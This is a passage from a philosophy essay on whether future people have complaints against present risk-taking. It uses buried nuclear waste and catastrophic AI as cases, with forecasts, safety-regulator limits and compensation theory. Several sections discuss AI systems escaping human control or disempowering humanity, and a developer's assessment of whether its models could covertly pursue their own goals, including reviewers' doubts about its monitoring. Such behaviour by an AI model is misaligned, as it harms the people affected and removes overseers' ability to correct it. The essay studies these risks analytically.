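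But the result depends on how good the good outcome is. If the risky policy had a 95 percent chance of leaving everyone at 130, it would score 110.5 and beat the safe policy, even with the same chance of falling to 40. A risk limit of 1 percent would rule out both versions of the risky policy. Meyer and Stelzer can give the risk more weight, but a large enough gain will outweigh it if the weight is finite. They accept that under bizarre conditions their view could require letting a few people fall below the threshold for the sake of many who are above it.

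Their rule also relies on probabilities that may be little more than guesses. They reply that we should do our best to estimate them, and that using expected value does not mean ignoring unlikely disasters, since a small chance of something terrible can matter more than the most likely outcome. They think low confidence in the predictions counts against a policy, but have not yet worked out how to include this in the rule.

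Stelzer (2018), in *Climate Change Induced Risk Imposition*, tests the approach on stratospheric injections. Because their risks are severe and very uncertain, the injections could realistically take people below the threshold. Stelzer does not think this rules them out, because every alternative may also carry unavoidable risks, and some harm may be wrongless because it comes from preventing something worse. He concludes that sufficientarians need a more complex account that can trade losses against benefits.

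Risk-averse sufficientarianism is therefore a good guide to choosing a policy, but it does not by itself determine whom the policy has wronged. Someone who falls to 40 under the best-scoring policy has an enormous shortfall, but whether she also has a complaint against those who chose the policy depends on which reading of her right is correct.

### How yearly risks add up

A small yearly risk can become a large one over a lifetime. If *h* is the chance that a disaster happens in any given year, provided it has not happened already, then the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*, and the chance of suffering it at some point in those years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. Over 80 years, a yearly risk of 0.1 percent becomes about 7.7 percent, and one of 0.01 percent becomes about 0.8 percent.

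If the risk limit applies to a whole life, the yearly limit has to be much lower. A limit of 1 percent over 80 years allows a yearly risk of only about 0.0126 percent, or roughly 1 in 8,000. Applying the limit to each policy separately is not enough. If twenty policies each add a lifetime risk of 0.5 percent, each is within the limit, but together they give a person a risk of about 9.5 percent. Yet perhaps nobody in particular has done anything the limit forbids.

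The total risk to someone not yet born includes the chance that the disaster happens before their birth. If there is a 5 percent chance that Chloe will be born into a ruined world, and she otherwise faces a yearly risk of 0.1 percent for 80 years, her total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.077, or about 12.3 percent.

The formula assumes that each year is a new gamble with the same odds, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a technology is either completely safe or has a 2 percent chance of causing disaster each year, and we think the two possibilities equally likely. The risk in the first year is 1 percent, which gives a lifetime risk of about 55 percent under the formula. The true figure is about 40 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that the technology is completely safe. Each year without a disaster is also some evidence that it is safe.

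### What a safety regulator tolerates

Some regulators already set risk limits. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains how Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, decides which risks are too high. Its figures are yearly risks of death for an individual.

| Yearly risk of death | What it marks | If it lasted 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Limit of what is tolerable for workers | 7.7 percent |
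| 1 in 10,000 | Limit for members of the public exposed in the wider interest of society | 0.8 percent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Below this, the risk is broadly acceptable | 0.008 percent |

Over a 40-year career, rather than 80 years, the workers' limit comes to about 3.9 percent. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, a company whose risks are in the tolerable range must still show that they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). If the risks are above the limit, the company must reduce them almost regardless of cost.

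HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year does not transfer easily to future people, even though they too bear risks for other people's benefit. HSE's figures count deaths, but someone can fall far below the sufficiency threshold without dying, as Chloe does, and a person who dies in an accident at 79 may have had more than enough. The figures for individuals also leave out how many people would die at once. HSE treats that separately, as societal risk, and a catastrophe that ruined everyone's life would be an extreme case of it. A yearly limit also suits a factory that runs for decades under inspection better than a single irreversible decision.

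The limits also rest on a kind of public agreement. HSE first published guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power stations after Sir Frank Layfield's report on the Sizewell B reactor inquiry. Layfield had said that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". Workers and neighbours can object to a limit or, in some cases, leave, but people born in 2150 cannot challenge either the limit or the sufficiency threshold in advance. If that difference matters, it is a reason to set their limit lower than 1 in 10,000, though it does not determine how much lower.

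## Whether catastrophic AI risk puts future people below the threshold

An AI catastrophe could take very different forms, unlike buried nuclear waste, which either leaks or doesn't. The complaint of anyone born later depends on the world she is born into. Suppose a government licenses a powerful AI system in 2030, and consider a woman who might be born in 2150. By then humanity may have died out, or people may have survived in a ruined world or under AI systems they cannot overrule. The systems may instead be working well but still be liable to escape human control at any time. Or the danger may have passed and left an AI windfall that either everybody shares or a few people own.

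Whether a future person has a complaint depends on how we read the threshold. On the outcome reading, what matters is her actual level. On the probability reading, it is the odds, when the government decided, that she would fall below the threshold. On the security reading, it is the danger she lives under.

| The world in 2150 | Outcome reading | Probability reading | Security reading |
|---|---|---|---|
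| Extinction before she could be born | Nobody to complain | Nobody to complain | Nobody to complain |
| Survivors in ruin or without control over their future | Complaint, if the threshold covers what she lacks | Complaint, if the risk exceeded the limit | Complaint, if the threshold covers what she lacks |
| A danger that continues through later lives | Complaint only if disaster takes her below the line | Complaint, if the risk exceeded the limit | Complaint, if the danger is grave |
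| Danger past, wealth shared | No complaint | Complaint, if the risk exceeded the limit | No complaint |
| Danger past, wealth concentrated | Complaint only if she is below the line | Complaint, if the risk exceeded the limit | Complaint only if she is below the line |

The condition in the second row matters because people could lose control to AI systems without becoming poor. They could be healthy and well fed but entirely unable to change how the systems run their world. They would then meet a threshold of basic needs but fall short of Nussbaum's, because her list of capabilities includes control over one's environment. They would also fall short of Rawls's threshold, which he sets at what a society needs to keep its institutions just.

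In the last row, a poor woman's complaint is against whoever distributes the wealth, who may not be the people who took the gamble. Her complaint is not really about the risk, since she would have the same one if the windfall had come from a perfectly safe technology and its owners had kept it.

On the probability reading, the verdict is the same in every row where she exists, because it depends only on what the government could have known in 2030. She could be the safest and richest person who ever lived and still have been wronged. This seems less strange if one agrees with Kumar that a reckless driver wrongs people he misses, though her complaint would be slight. Whether she has any complaint depends on how large the risk was.

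### Extinction and the missing claimants

Extinction is presumably the worst of the five outcomes, yet it is the only one in which no later person has a complaint on any reading, because nobody is born afterwards. The people it kills can still have complaints. If an AI system kills everybody in 2045, an eight-year-old girl dies having had far less than enough, and she has a complaint even if her parents would never have met had AI developed more slowly.

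Suppose, with invented numbers, that one policy carries a 5 percent chance that everyone born afterwards lives in ruins, and another carries a 5 percent chance of extinction. Under a rights threshold with a risk limit of 1 percent, the first policy wrongs later people and the second does not, because extinction leaves nobody living below the threshold. Shelters that let a few thousand people survive an otherwise total catastrophe would then create complaints where there had been none, although most people would think it better to have the shelters.

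Kumar thinks such a choice is wrong but wrongs no one. He compares it to an entitlement that comes into being when people act, but that no one stands in the right relation to claim. His account covers less of what we need to say about extinction than it may seem to. For him, a standpoint counts only if it describes people who exist, who have existed or whom we have reason to expect, and it includes no interest in coming to exist. So future people can object only to the chance that their lives will be ruined or cut short.

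Suppose the licence carried a 4 percent chance of extinction and a 1 percent chance of ruin, and extinction occurred. Kumar can say that the choice was wrong, but as far as later generations are concerned, it was wrong because of the 1 percent chance of ruin. Without that risk, there would be no objection to the 4 percent chance of extinction from the standpoint of people born afterwards. If extinction had been certain, that standpoint would not have existed.

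A defender of threshold rights can reply that they were never meant to be the whole of ethics. People alive when extinction comes have a right not to be killed, which is already a very strong objection to causing it. Those who also think the loss of all later generations is bad in itself need a further premise, such as McMahan's view that there is a moral reason to cause people to exist with lives well worth living. Meyer and Roser deny that people who never exist have claims, so they would have to base an objection to that loss on something other than justice to future people. This limit seems acceptable, because the theory explains what complaints people living after a catastrophe could have against us, and it was always unlikely to explain why a world without people would be bad.

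### The chance of being born in the ruins

Only people who exist can complain, so the probability that matters for the woman born in 2150 is the probability of ruin given that she exists. Suppose that catastrophe has a probability of 5 percent, made up of a 4 percent chance of extinction and a 1 percent chance of leaving survivors below the threshold. The chance of no catastrophe is then 95 percent. If the ruined world and the undamaged one have equal populations, a later person's chance of being one of the survivors is 1 ÷ (1 + 95), or about 1.04 percent. The calculation excludes the 4 percent chance of extinction because no later people would exist in that case.

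More generally, if *r* is the probability of ruin, *g* the probability of no catastrophe and *m* the population of the ruined world as a fraction of the undamaged one, her chance is *rm* ÷ (*rm* + *g*). The result is very sensitive to these inputs.

| Invented case | Ruin | Extinction | No catastrophe | Population of ruined world | Chance of being born in ruins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 4% | 95% | Equal | 1.04% |
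| Every catastrophe leaves survivors | 5% | 0% | 95% | Equal | 5% |
| Every catastrophe is total | 0% | 5% | 95% | None | 0% |
| Few survivors | 1% | 4% | 95% | One tenth | 0.1% |
| Extinction almost certain | 1% | 90% | 9% | Equal | 10% |

In the last case, extinction affects later people's complaints, but only indirectly. A higher probability of extinction increases the share of possible future people who live in ruins.

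The fourth case raises a doubt about the method. Her chance falls to a tenth because the ruined world has fewer people in it, but life there is no better and the world is no less likely to come about. By the same arithmetic, a government could bring a dangerous policy within the limit by planning for a larger population if things go well. Kumar's account of risk as the proportion of a group to whom something happens seems to lead to this way of counting. The alternative is to calculate the probability that people in 2150 live in ruins, given that anyone is alive then. That probability is 1 in 96 whatever the population sizes. This second method seems better for a right owed to whoever comes to exist, since adding happy people in other outcomes does nothing for those who need the right.

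The figure also includes only shortfalls caused by a catastrophe before she is born. It would be higher if it included disasters during her life and poverty in a world that escaped catastrophe.

### What forecasters now expect

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill off humanity, and people who quote a "p(doom)" mean different things by it. Some mean only literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. But several groups have recently asked experts more careful questions.

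The most useful forecasts for this purpose come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of the panel from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was about a global AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The experts also answered it under two scenarios, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

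In September the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading language models similar questions and took the median of their forecasts. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the results alongside the panel's.

| Probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
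| Median expert, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four language models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. The institute takes these forecasts seriously partly because a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That result is decent evidence that models can forecast questions with answers within months, but weaker evidence that they can forecast 2100.

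*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider class of harms. It reports a survey of 272 experts, held in three rounds in late 2025, in which the experts saw one another's anonymous reasoning and could revise their answers. A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale intangible damage. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21.5 percent from AI with dangerous capabilities and 18 percent from the concentration of power and wealth. With cost-effective precautions, the figures fell to 12 and 11 percent. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable.

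These numbers are far higher than the panel's, mainly because they include much less severe events. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count, though it might leave nobody in 2150 worse off. Permanent authoritarian rule would also count, and it could put everyone born afterwards below a threshold that includes political freedom.

Surveys that ask about "existential" risk are the hardest to use. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered one such question, which asked how likely it is that future progress in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently disempowered. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The question comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After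 a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 respondents to that survey gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The question sets no date, and it combines extinction, which leaves no later claimants, with permanent disempowerment, which could make every later person a claimant. We therefore can't put the 10 percent into the formula without guessing how to divide it between the two outcomes.

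A 2022 tournament gives some idea of how the risk divides between extinction and catastrophes with survivors. The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports that the experts put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent and of AI extinction at 3 percent, while the superforecasters put them at 2.13 and 0.38 percent. The levels are out of date, but in both groups' forecasts at least three quarters of the catastrophe risk comes from catastrophes that leave survivors. In the starting case above, by contrast, four fifths of the risk is extinction.

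If a quarter of the panel's 5 percent by 2100 is extinction, there is a 3.75 percent chance of a catastrophe with survivors and a 98.75 percent chance that somebody is left alive. If every society that survived a catastrophe were still in ruins in 2150, the woman's chance of being born into one would be 3.75 ÷ 98.75, or 3.8 percent. If only a quarter of them were, it would be about 0.95 percent. So with an invented limit of 1 percent, the answer depends on how quickly societies recover, which none of these surveys covers. In the rapid-progress scenario, the two figures are 7.7 and 1.9 percent, both above the limit. All these figures leave out a loss of control that kills few people, because the panel's question was only about deaths.

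The case is clearer for someone born in 2050, who will probably also owe her existence to decisions made now. The panel's medians imply about a 3 percent chance of a catastrophe between 2050 and 2100, given that none has happened before, or roughly 1 in 1,600 a year. Assuming again that a quarter of catastrophes kill everyone and the rest kill only the minimum of 10 percent, the average catastrophe kills about a third of the people alive. Her yearly risk of dying in one is then about 1 in 5,000, twice the British safety regulator's limit for members of the public. This calculation is rough, since it subtracts one median from another, and the limit was designed for factories and power stations. But the calculation doesn't depend on the lives of survivors or the size of future populations, and it avoids the problem of missing claimants, because she exists and the catastrophe kills her.

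### How much the developers themselves know

Those forecasts cover whole decades, while evidence about current systems comes largely from the companies that build them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own. One reason it gives is that they are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The company rated this risk "low". According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it had previously rated the risk "very low".

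METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mostly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or its training of the models. They judged the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They had a poorer opinion of the company's monitoring than outsiders would have formed, because they saw examples that the public version omits. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal report. Anthropic could veto the review, though METR says that the company made no redactions and that no conclusion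 changed.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November and based on much more access. It covered the danger from AI that automates AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

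On the probability reading, a risk described only as "low" can't be compared with a limit of 1 percent, and if the assessors doubt that they would notice a higher risk, the range of reasonable estimates has to include that higher risk. A model that is safe because it is weak also tells us little about its stronger successors, while the person born in 2050 faces the total risk from all of them. Each release could pass its own test and the series could still breach her limit, just as twenty policies within the limit can add up to one large risk.

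### Whether the gains cancel the exposure

One reply is that AI could also lift enormous numbers of people above the threshold by curing diseases and ending poverty. If a woman born in 2150 can expect to be better off overall because of AI, perhaps she has no complaint about the risk.

This is a good reply when the gains are themselves reductions in shortfall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of people born in 2150 would fall below the line in a world without advanced AI. With AI, there is a 1 percent chance of ruin, in which everyone falls below, a 4 percent chance of extinction, and a 95 percent chance of a world where only 3 percent fall below. Given that a person is born in 2150, her chance of falling below with AI is (1 + 95 × 0.03) ÷ 96, or about 4 percent. Both options exceed a limit of 1 percent, but AI has more than halved the chance of the harm she would complain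 about. Someone who holds that the government must keep harm to a minimum should excuse it for choosing AI. Harman's view about preventing worse harms of the same kind supports the same conclusion.

Gains above the threshold, by contrast, do not reduce a person's chance of falling below it. Suppose that without AI only 0.5 percent of people would fall below it, and that with AI only the survivors of a catastrophe would. A future person's chance of falling below has then doubled to about 1 percent, even though she might live at 600 instead of 150 if no catastrophe occurs. Strong sufficientarians would ignore the extra 450 points, but Meyer and Stelzer's risk-averse rule would let a large enough gain outweigh the danger.

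The comparison so far is between AI and no AI, but the government in the earlier example could also have waited ten years for better safety research. Suppose that waiting cuts the chance of ruin to 0.2 percent and of extinction to 0.8 percent. People born in 2150 would have the same medicine whether it arrived in 2035 or 2045, so 3 percent still fall below the threshold in the undamaged world. The chance that someone born in 2150 falls below it is then (0.2 + 99 × 0.03) ÷ 99.2, or 3.2 percent, compared with 4 percent if the government hurries. People like Ana, who may die before the treatments exist, gain most from haste. Bostrom's life expectancy argument is about them, and it gives someone born a century later hardly any reason to accept the extra risk.

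Delay could still be bad for her if a more reckless developer got there first, or if AI would have prevented some other disaster. The panel's forecasts are a rough check on the second possibility. With rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent, and of one from AI at 10 percent, which leaves about 5 percentage points for other causes. With slow progress, the chance of one from AI is 2 percent, about 30 percent of the total risk, which leaves nearly 5 points for other causes. So the experts do not seem to expect faster AI progress to greatly reduce the risk of other catastrophes by 2100. However, medians can't strictly be subtracted this way, and the questions leave out ordinary disease and poverty, where AI might do the most good.

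The gains also have to reach her. If a few people own the windfall, someone born poor has lived under the danger (or inherited its results) without the benefit that was supposed to justify it. This is more than a theoretical worry, since the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave catastrophic concentration of power and wealth a probability of 18 percent. And if safety has a minimum of its own, as it does on the security reading, wealth cannot make up for a lack of it. So the expected gain can show that a gamble was reasonable for people in her position only if the gains are shared and prevent shortfalls, and a slower course would not have secured them too.

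Even if the odds were favourable, a woman born after the catastrophe is just as far below the threshold as if the gamble had been reckless. The odds may excuse the people who took the gamble, but she receives none of the benefits it might have brought.

### The right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the threat of extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, under which governments should not delay preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty if waiting could have irreversible consequences. They regard this as a general principle of international law and use it to interpret the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. Experts disagree about the probability that AI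 will cause human extinction but generally accept that it isn't zero. Given the stakes, Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must act before the disagreement is settled.

The argument has two advantages over a risk limit. It does not need a precise probability, which helps because estimates differ. The median expert estimate is 5 percent by 2100, while the estimate from a group of language models is 12.3 percent. It also covers extinction directly, because everyone whom the catastrophe killed would have had a right to life. That includes people who are not yet born but will be alive when it happens, just as the bomb in the kindergarten closet violates the rights of children born after the criminal planted it. However, the argument still gives no claim to people who would never be born. It also offers less protection to people who survive in poverty or under the control of machines,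 unless one adds something like Caney's rights to health and subsistence.

The legal premise is open to dispute, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact content of the precautionary principle is unsettled. A probability merely above zero cannot be enough to trigger a duty, because almost any new technology has some remote chance of causing disaster, and the paralysis objection would apply again. The argument therefore needs a minimum standard of evidence. Surveys in which experts put the risk at several percent probably meet any sensible standard, so this requirement may matter less for AI than for other technologies.

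A harder problem is that the right to life could support either launching AI or delaying it. If states must protect people from disease as well as from dangerous machines, a rule that delayed AI might lead to the deaths of patients who needed the treatments it would have produced. Precaution alone therefore does not settle whether to launch or delay. But this conflict is mostly between the interests of people now living. Someone born in 2150 has little to lose from a later start, so her right to life almost entirely supports caution.

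Druzin and colleagues describe a duty to take regulatory action, which a state could presumably fulfil without preventing catastrophe. The duty is therefore closer to the probability reading than to the outcome reading. A person killed in the catastrophe could complain that her government had done too little, but not simply that she had died.

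## What compensation would require

Chloe may have a good complaint against the government whose licence led to her ruined world and still not know how much to ask for. The usual measure of compensation is whatever would make the victim "whole again", as *The Inheritance-Based Claim to Reparations* puts it. For Ana that is the 35 points she lost, but Chloe has no comparable loss to measure, because she would never have lived without the licence.

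Descendants of the victims of past injustice face the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Robert, a descendant of people whom slave traders kidnapped in Africa. If his ancestors had stayed free, he would never have been born. Compensating him fully on the usual measure would therefore mean bringing about a situation in which he does not exist.

Herstein explains in *Historic Injustice, Group Membership and Harm to Individuals* (2009) that this holds whether we think a life worth living is better for a person than never existing or think the two cannot be compared. The choice between these views matters only for people whose lives are not worth living, who could claim compensation on the first view but not the second.

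Changing the baseline doesn't help much. *Corrective Justice, Harm, and Reparations for Historical Injustice* (Winterbottom 2012) argues that corrective justice, which requires people to repair the wrongful harm they cause, needs a comparative account of harm. Its baseline is where the victim would be if the wrongdoer had done the least that duty required. If Bob owes you $100 and pays nothing, you are $100 below it. But if the government had a duty not to bring people into existence below the threshold, doing the least that duty required would have meant that Chloe never existed. If Winterbottom is right, whatever she receives will not be repair in the strict sense. She could still be owed it because of what earlier people did, and that would distinguish it from charity or an ordinary share of society's wealth.

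### Four other measures

Several other measures avoid the question of where Chloe would have been.

**Making up the shortfall** fits the threshold account of harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is fully compensated on this account when she does not fall below the threshold. Ada, at 70, can claim the 30 points she is short if she can show that the wrong led to her being below the threshold. One difficulty is that a sufficientarian society would owe her those 30 points anyway, and would owe as much to a neighbour whom an earthquake had left at 70. The wrong makes a particular party liable, and perhaps gives a reason to pay Ada first, but it does not change the amount. Money also cannot always close the gap. In Parfit's example of a radiation disease that kills people at about 40, no payment will give the victims the decades they lose.

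**Making the person safe** means bringing her risk back under the limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buried waste exposes a woman to a constant yearly risk that adds up to 10 percent over 80 years. If engineers remove the waste when she is 40, they spare her the remaining risk, but she has already run a risk of about 5.1 percent, well above a limit of 1 percent. On the security reading, this is a good remedy because her shortfall lasts only as long as the danger does. On the probability reading, the community wronged her when it chose to bury the waste that way, and digging it up fulfills its duty only late and in part. Removing the waste also does not help people it has already poisoned.

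**Compensating people for exposure** extends the Risk Compensation Principle to people who did not exist when others took the risk. One simple formula multiplies the excess risk by the shortfall it threatens. With a risk of 10 percent, a limit of 1 percent and a possible shortfall of 30 points, each exposed person gets 0.09 × 30 = 2.7 points. People who escape the waste end up slightly better off, and people whom it poisons are still 27.3 points short. Economists often value a risk by what someone would accept to run it. That method applies to a person who could have stayed out of danger, which Chloe never could. It may also give no answer when the risk is large, since many people would refuse any sum.

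**Handing over the gains** is what lawyers call disgorgement. In English law, a trustee who makes an unauthorised profit from the trust must generally give it up even if the trust has lost nothing. Winterbottom classes disgorgement with compensation as a backward-looking aim, because the duty to give up an unjust gain depends on the past wrong that produced it. Disgorgement largely avoids the non-identity problem, because the gain is measured against the position the wrongdoer would have been in without the wrong, and the wrongdoer would have existed either way.

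It is hard to decide which gains the wrong produced. Suppose a company earns $10 trillion from a system it releases in 2030 and would have earned $9 trillion from a safer version in 2040. Only $1 trillion comes from the haste. If the haste wronged the ten billion people born over the following decades, each can claim $100. If nobody could ever have built a safer version, the whole $10 trillion comes from the wrong, and each can claim $1,000. Both sums are far smaller than the shortfall of someone living in ruins, and they would be the same if nobody had a shortfall.

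| Measure | Who can claim | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Making up the shortfall | People whom the wrong has left below the threshold | Exposed people who stayed above it, and people who have died |
| Making the person safe | People still in danger | People already harmed, and people whose danger has passed |
| Paying for exposure | Everyone whose risk exceeded the limit | Nobody exposed, but the unlucky receive far less than their shortfall |
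| Handing over the gains | Everyone wronged, if the wrong made a profit | Everyone, if the wrongdoer ended up with nothing |

A person could also have more than one of these claims. A woman who lived beside the waste for forty years and then fell ill might ask for compensation for both her shortfall and her exposure. Paying her for both seems to count the same danger twice, unless one agrees with Kumar that the exposure wronged her whether or not it led to harm.

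### Failing to pay as a new wrong

The philosophers George Sher and Bernard Boxill independently found a way to keep the usual measure for some identity-dependent people. They were writing about the descendants of victims of past injustice, and the idea is now often called the subsequent-wrong argument. Winterbottom sets it out with a wrongdoer, Xander, and three generations of one family:

1. Xander wrongfully harms Yogi and owes him compensation.
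2. Xander never pays. This is a further wrong, and it continues for as long as he fails to pay.
3. Yogi has a daughter, Zena. She may owe her existence to the original harm, but not to anything Xander fails to do after her conception.
4. If Xander had paid Yogi after Zena's conception, Yogi would have spent some of the money on her.
5. So Xander's failure to pay has made Zena worse off than she would have been, and he owes her compensation for that loss.
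6. If he does not pay Zena either, her son Achilles acquires a claim in the same way.

The argument leaves the non-identity problem standing. It simply looks for a wrong that happens late enough for its victim to exist already.

The amounts may shrink quickly. If Xander owes Yogi $100,000 and each parent in the family would spend 40 percent of any compensation on the next generation, then Zena has lost $40,000, Achilles $16,000 and his child $6,400. Sher accepts that claims weaken with time. But Butt (2013), in *Inheriting rights to reparation*, objects that this treats the failure to pay as a single event, when the wrongdoer is refusing again at every moment. His example is a man who bets everything he has on the number 13 each birthday and always loses. If someone has refused for ten years to pay this man compensation, Butt thinks he is still owed it, even though he would have gambled the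 money away if he had been paid at the start, because he should also have received it after his last bet. By the same reasoning, Xander still owed Yogi the whole sum on the day before Yogi died, and if he had paid it then, Zena might have inherited all of it.

Cohen (2009), in *Compensation for Historic Injustices*, considers another objection, that Yogi would have been free to spend all the money on himself, so Zena has lost only a windfall. According to Winterbottom, Cohen answers that Yogi was not morally free to withhold it from her, presumably because parents owe their children support. Winterbottom thinks the original argument never required Zena to have a right to the money. Boxill holds that it is enough for Xander to wrong somebody and for Zena to suffer as a result. Winterbottom imagines a governor who is about to spare a condemned prisoner when the prisoner's enemy forces her to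 let the execution go ahead. The governor was free to refuse mercy, but that does not excuse the enemy. Still, Winterbottom agrees with Cohen that Boxill and Sher have not done enough to show that the child has a claim of her own.

Chloe could use the argument if, for example, she is Ana's granddaughter. If the government never compensated Ana for the 35 points she lost through the licence, it made her children poorer after they were conceived, and they had less to spend on Chloe. Chloe's claim would not depend on a threshold. But she can recover only what would have reached her through two generations, which may be far less than her shortfall. And if the catastrophe left nobody able to pay Ana, failing to pay her was hardly a wrong, so Chloe would have no claim based on it.

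A more direct version begins with Chloe's own claim. Suppose that people below the threshold have a right to be brought up to it. From the moment Chloe exists, anyone who owes her this and does not provide it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been, in the ordinary comparative sense. What she is owed can then grow beyond the original shortfall. Butt describes a hit-and-run driver who injures a woman just before she starts a medical degree. The driver could pay for her treatment in time but does not, so she loses her university place and ends up in a worse job. The cost of the treatment no longer covers what she is owed. Similarly, if Chloe needs an operation at 20 and does not get it until 40, paying for the operation alone isn't enough. However, this version assumes the threshold right, so it cannot show that Chloe had a claim in the first place.

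This argument is most useful for continuing dangers. Once a woman has been conceived, anyone who could remove the waste but leaves it in the ground is exposing an existing person to a risk she would otherwise avoid. Anyone who keeps running an AI system that might escape human control is also exposing existing people to such a risk. Their complaints are ordinary ones about present conduct and do not depend on what earlier people did.

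### Herstein's objection

An earlier article, Herstein's *Historic Justice and the Non-Identity Problem* (2008), gives three reasons why this approach cannot cover every case. Some wrongs cause harm that skips generations, so no chain of unpaid debts connects the wrongdoer with the eventual victims. The approach also justifies payment for the wrong reason, because descendants usually complain about the original wrong, not about a later failure to pay for it. And it doesn't distinguish descendants from other people who would have gained if the victims had received their money, such as the car dealer if Yogi would have spent the money on a new car.

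The last of these may be the easiest to answer. Winterbottom suggests limiting compensation to harms suitably related to the wrong, and a parent's spending on a child is much more closely related to it than a sale to a customer is. The point about wrong reasons is stronger, though a person who badly needs help might not mind which wrong entitles her to it.

Delayed harm is the main problem for threshold rights, and Parfit's Risky Policy is a case of it. The waste harms nobody for two centuries, so the generations in between have no unpaid claims to pass on to the victims. An AI catastrophe in 2045 that impoverished everyone at once would create a chain of inherited claims, because Ana and her contemporaries would be its first victims. A catastrophe in 2140, after a century of prosperity, would create no such chain. People alive by then could complain about whoever had failed to prevent it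 during their lifetimes, but the subsequent-wrong argument would give them no claim against the people who took the gamble in 2030.

In the 2009 article, Herstein himself proposes that people can suffer harm through the groups they belong to. On his view, some attachments to a community are part of who a person is, so a lasting harm to the community also harms her. He calls this constitutive harm and argues that the value of her own existence cannot offset it. He has in mind groups such as the descendants of enslaved people. One could perhaps extend the idea to humanity after a loss of control, so that even a comfortable person born under AI rule would suffer harm because her species had lost its independence. That would depend on whether she identified with humanity as people do with a nation or a community, and many people might not. It also seems hard to put a sum on such a harm.

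### What courts have awarded

Wrongful life suits are the closest courts have come to Chloe's situation. In *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982), the Supreme Court of California considered the case of Joy Turpin, who was born deaf. According to the complaint, a specialist negligently tested the hearing of her older sister, Hope, in 1976 and told Hope's paediatrician that it was normal, when Hope was completely deaf from a hereditary condition. Their parents conceived Joy before learning that Hope was deaf. The parents said they would not have conceived Joy if they had known.

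Joy asked for general damages, which cover harms such as pain and suffering, and for the extra cost of teaching, training and hearing equipment over her lifetime. The court refused the general damages. Damages are meant to put the plaintiff where she would have been without the negligence, and without it Joy would not have been born. Comparing her life with never having been born was "outside the realm of human competence". Some other courts had held that life is always preferable, but this court thought society might disagree in the worst cases.

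But the court allowed her to claim the extra expenses, relying partly on a rule that a benefit from the wrong reduces damages only for harm to the same interest. The pleasure Joy got from existing had to count against general damages for her suffering, but it did nothing to offset the bills. One might question this, since existing also gives Joy whatever she will earn. The court's more practical argument seems stronger. Parents could already recover these costs, and it would be arbitrary if a child's care depended on whether her parents were still available to sue. Justice Mosk, dissenting, thought it inconsistent to allow one kind of damages and refuse the other for the same wrong.

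The High Court of Australia's *Harriton v Stephens* (2006) shows what can happen to a child without the California rule. Alexia Harriton's mother had a fever and a rash early in pregnancy and asked her doctor whether it was rubella. He said it was not. Alexia was born blind and deaf, with severe physical and intellectual disabilities that require constant care. Both sides agreed that the doctor was negligent if he owed Alexia a duty, and that her mother would have ended the pregnancy if she had known she had rubella. The court dismissed Alexia's claim, including the part for medical expenses, and her parents had missed the deadline for their own suit, so the family could not recover the cost of her care.

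Stretton (2006) identifies two grounds for the decision in *Harriton v Stephens* and *Waller v James*, which were decided together. The court held that proving damage would require an impossible comparison between existence and non-existence, and that allowing wrongful life claims would be bad legal policy. Stretton thinks neither ground was justified, but most courts have also rejected such claims. Caldwell (2010) counts 24 American states that have denied them.

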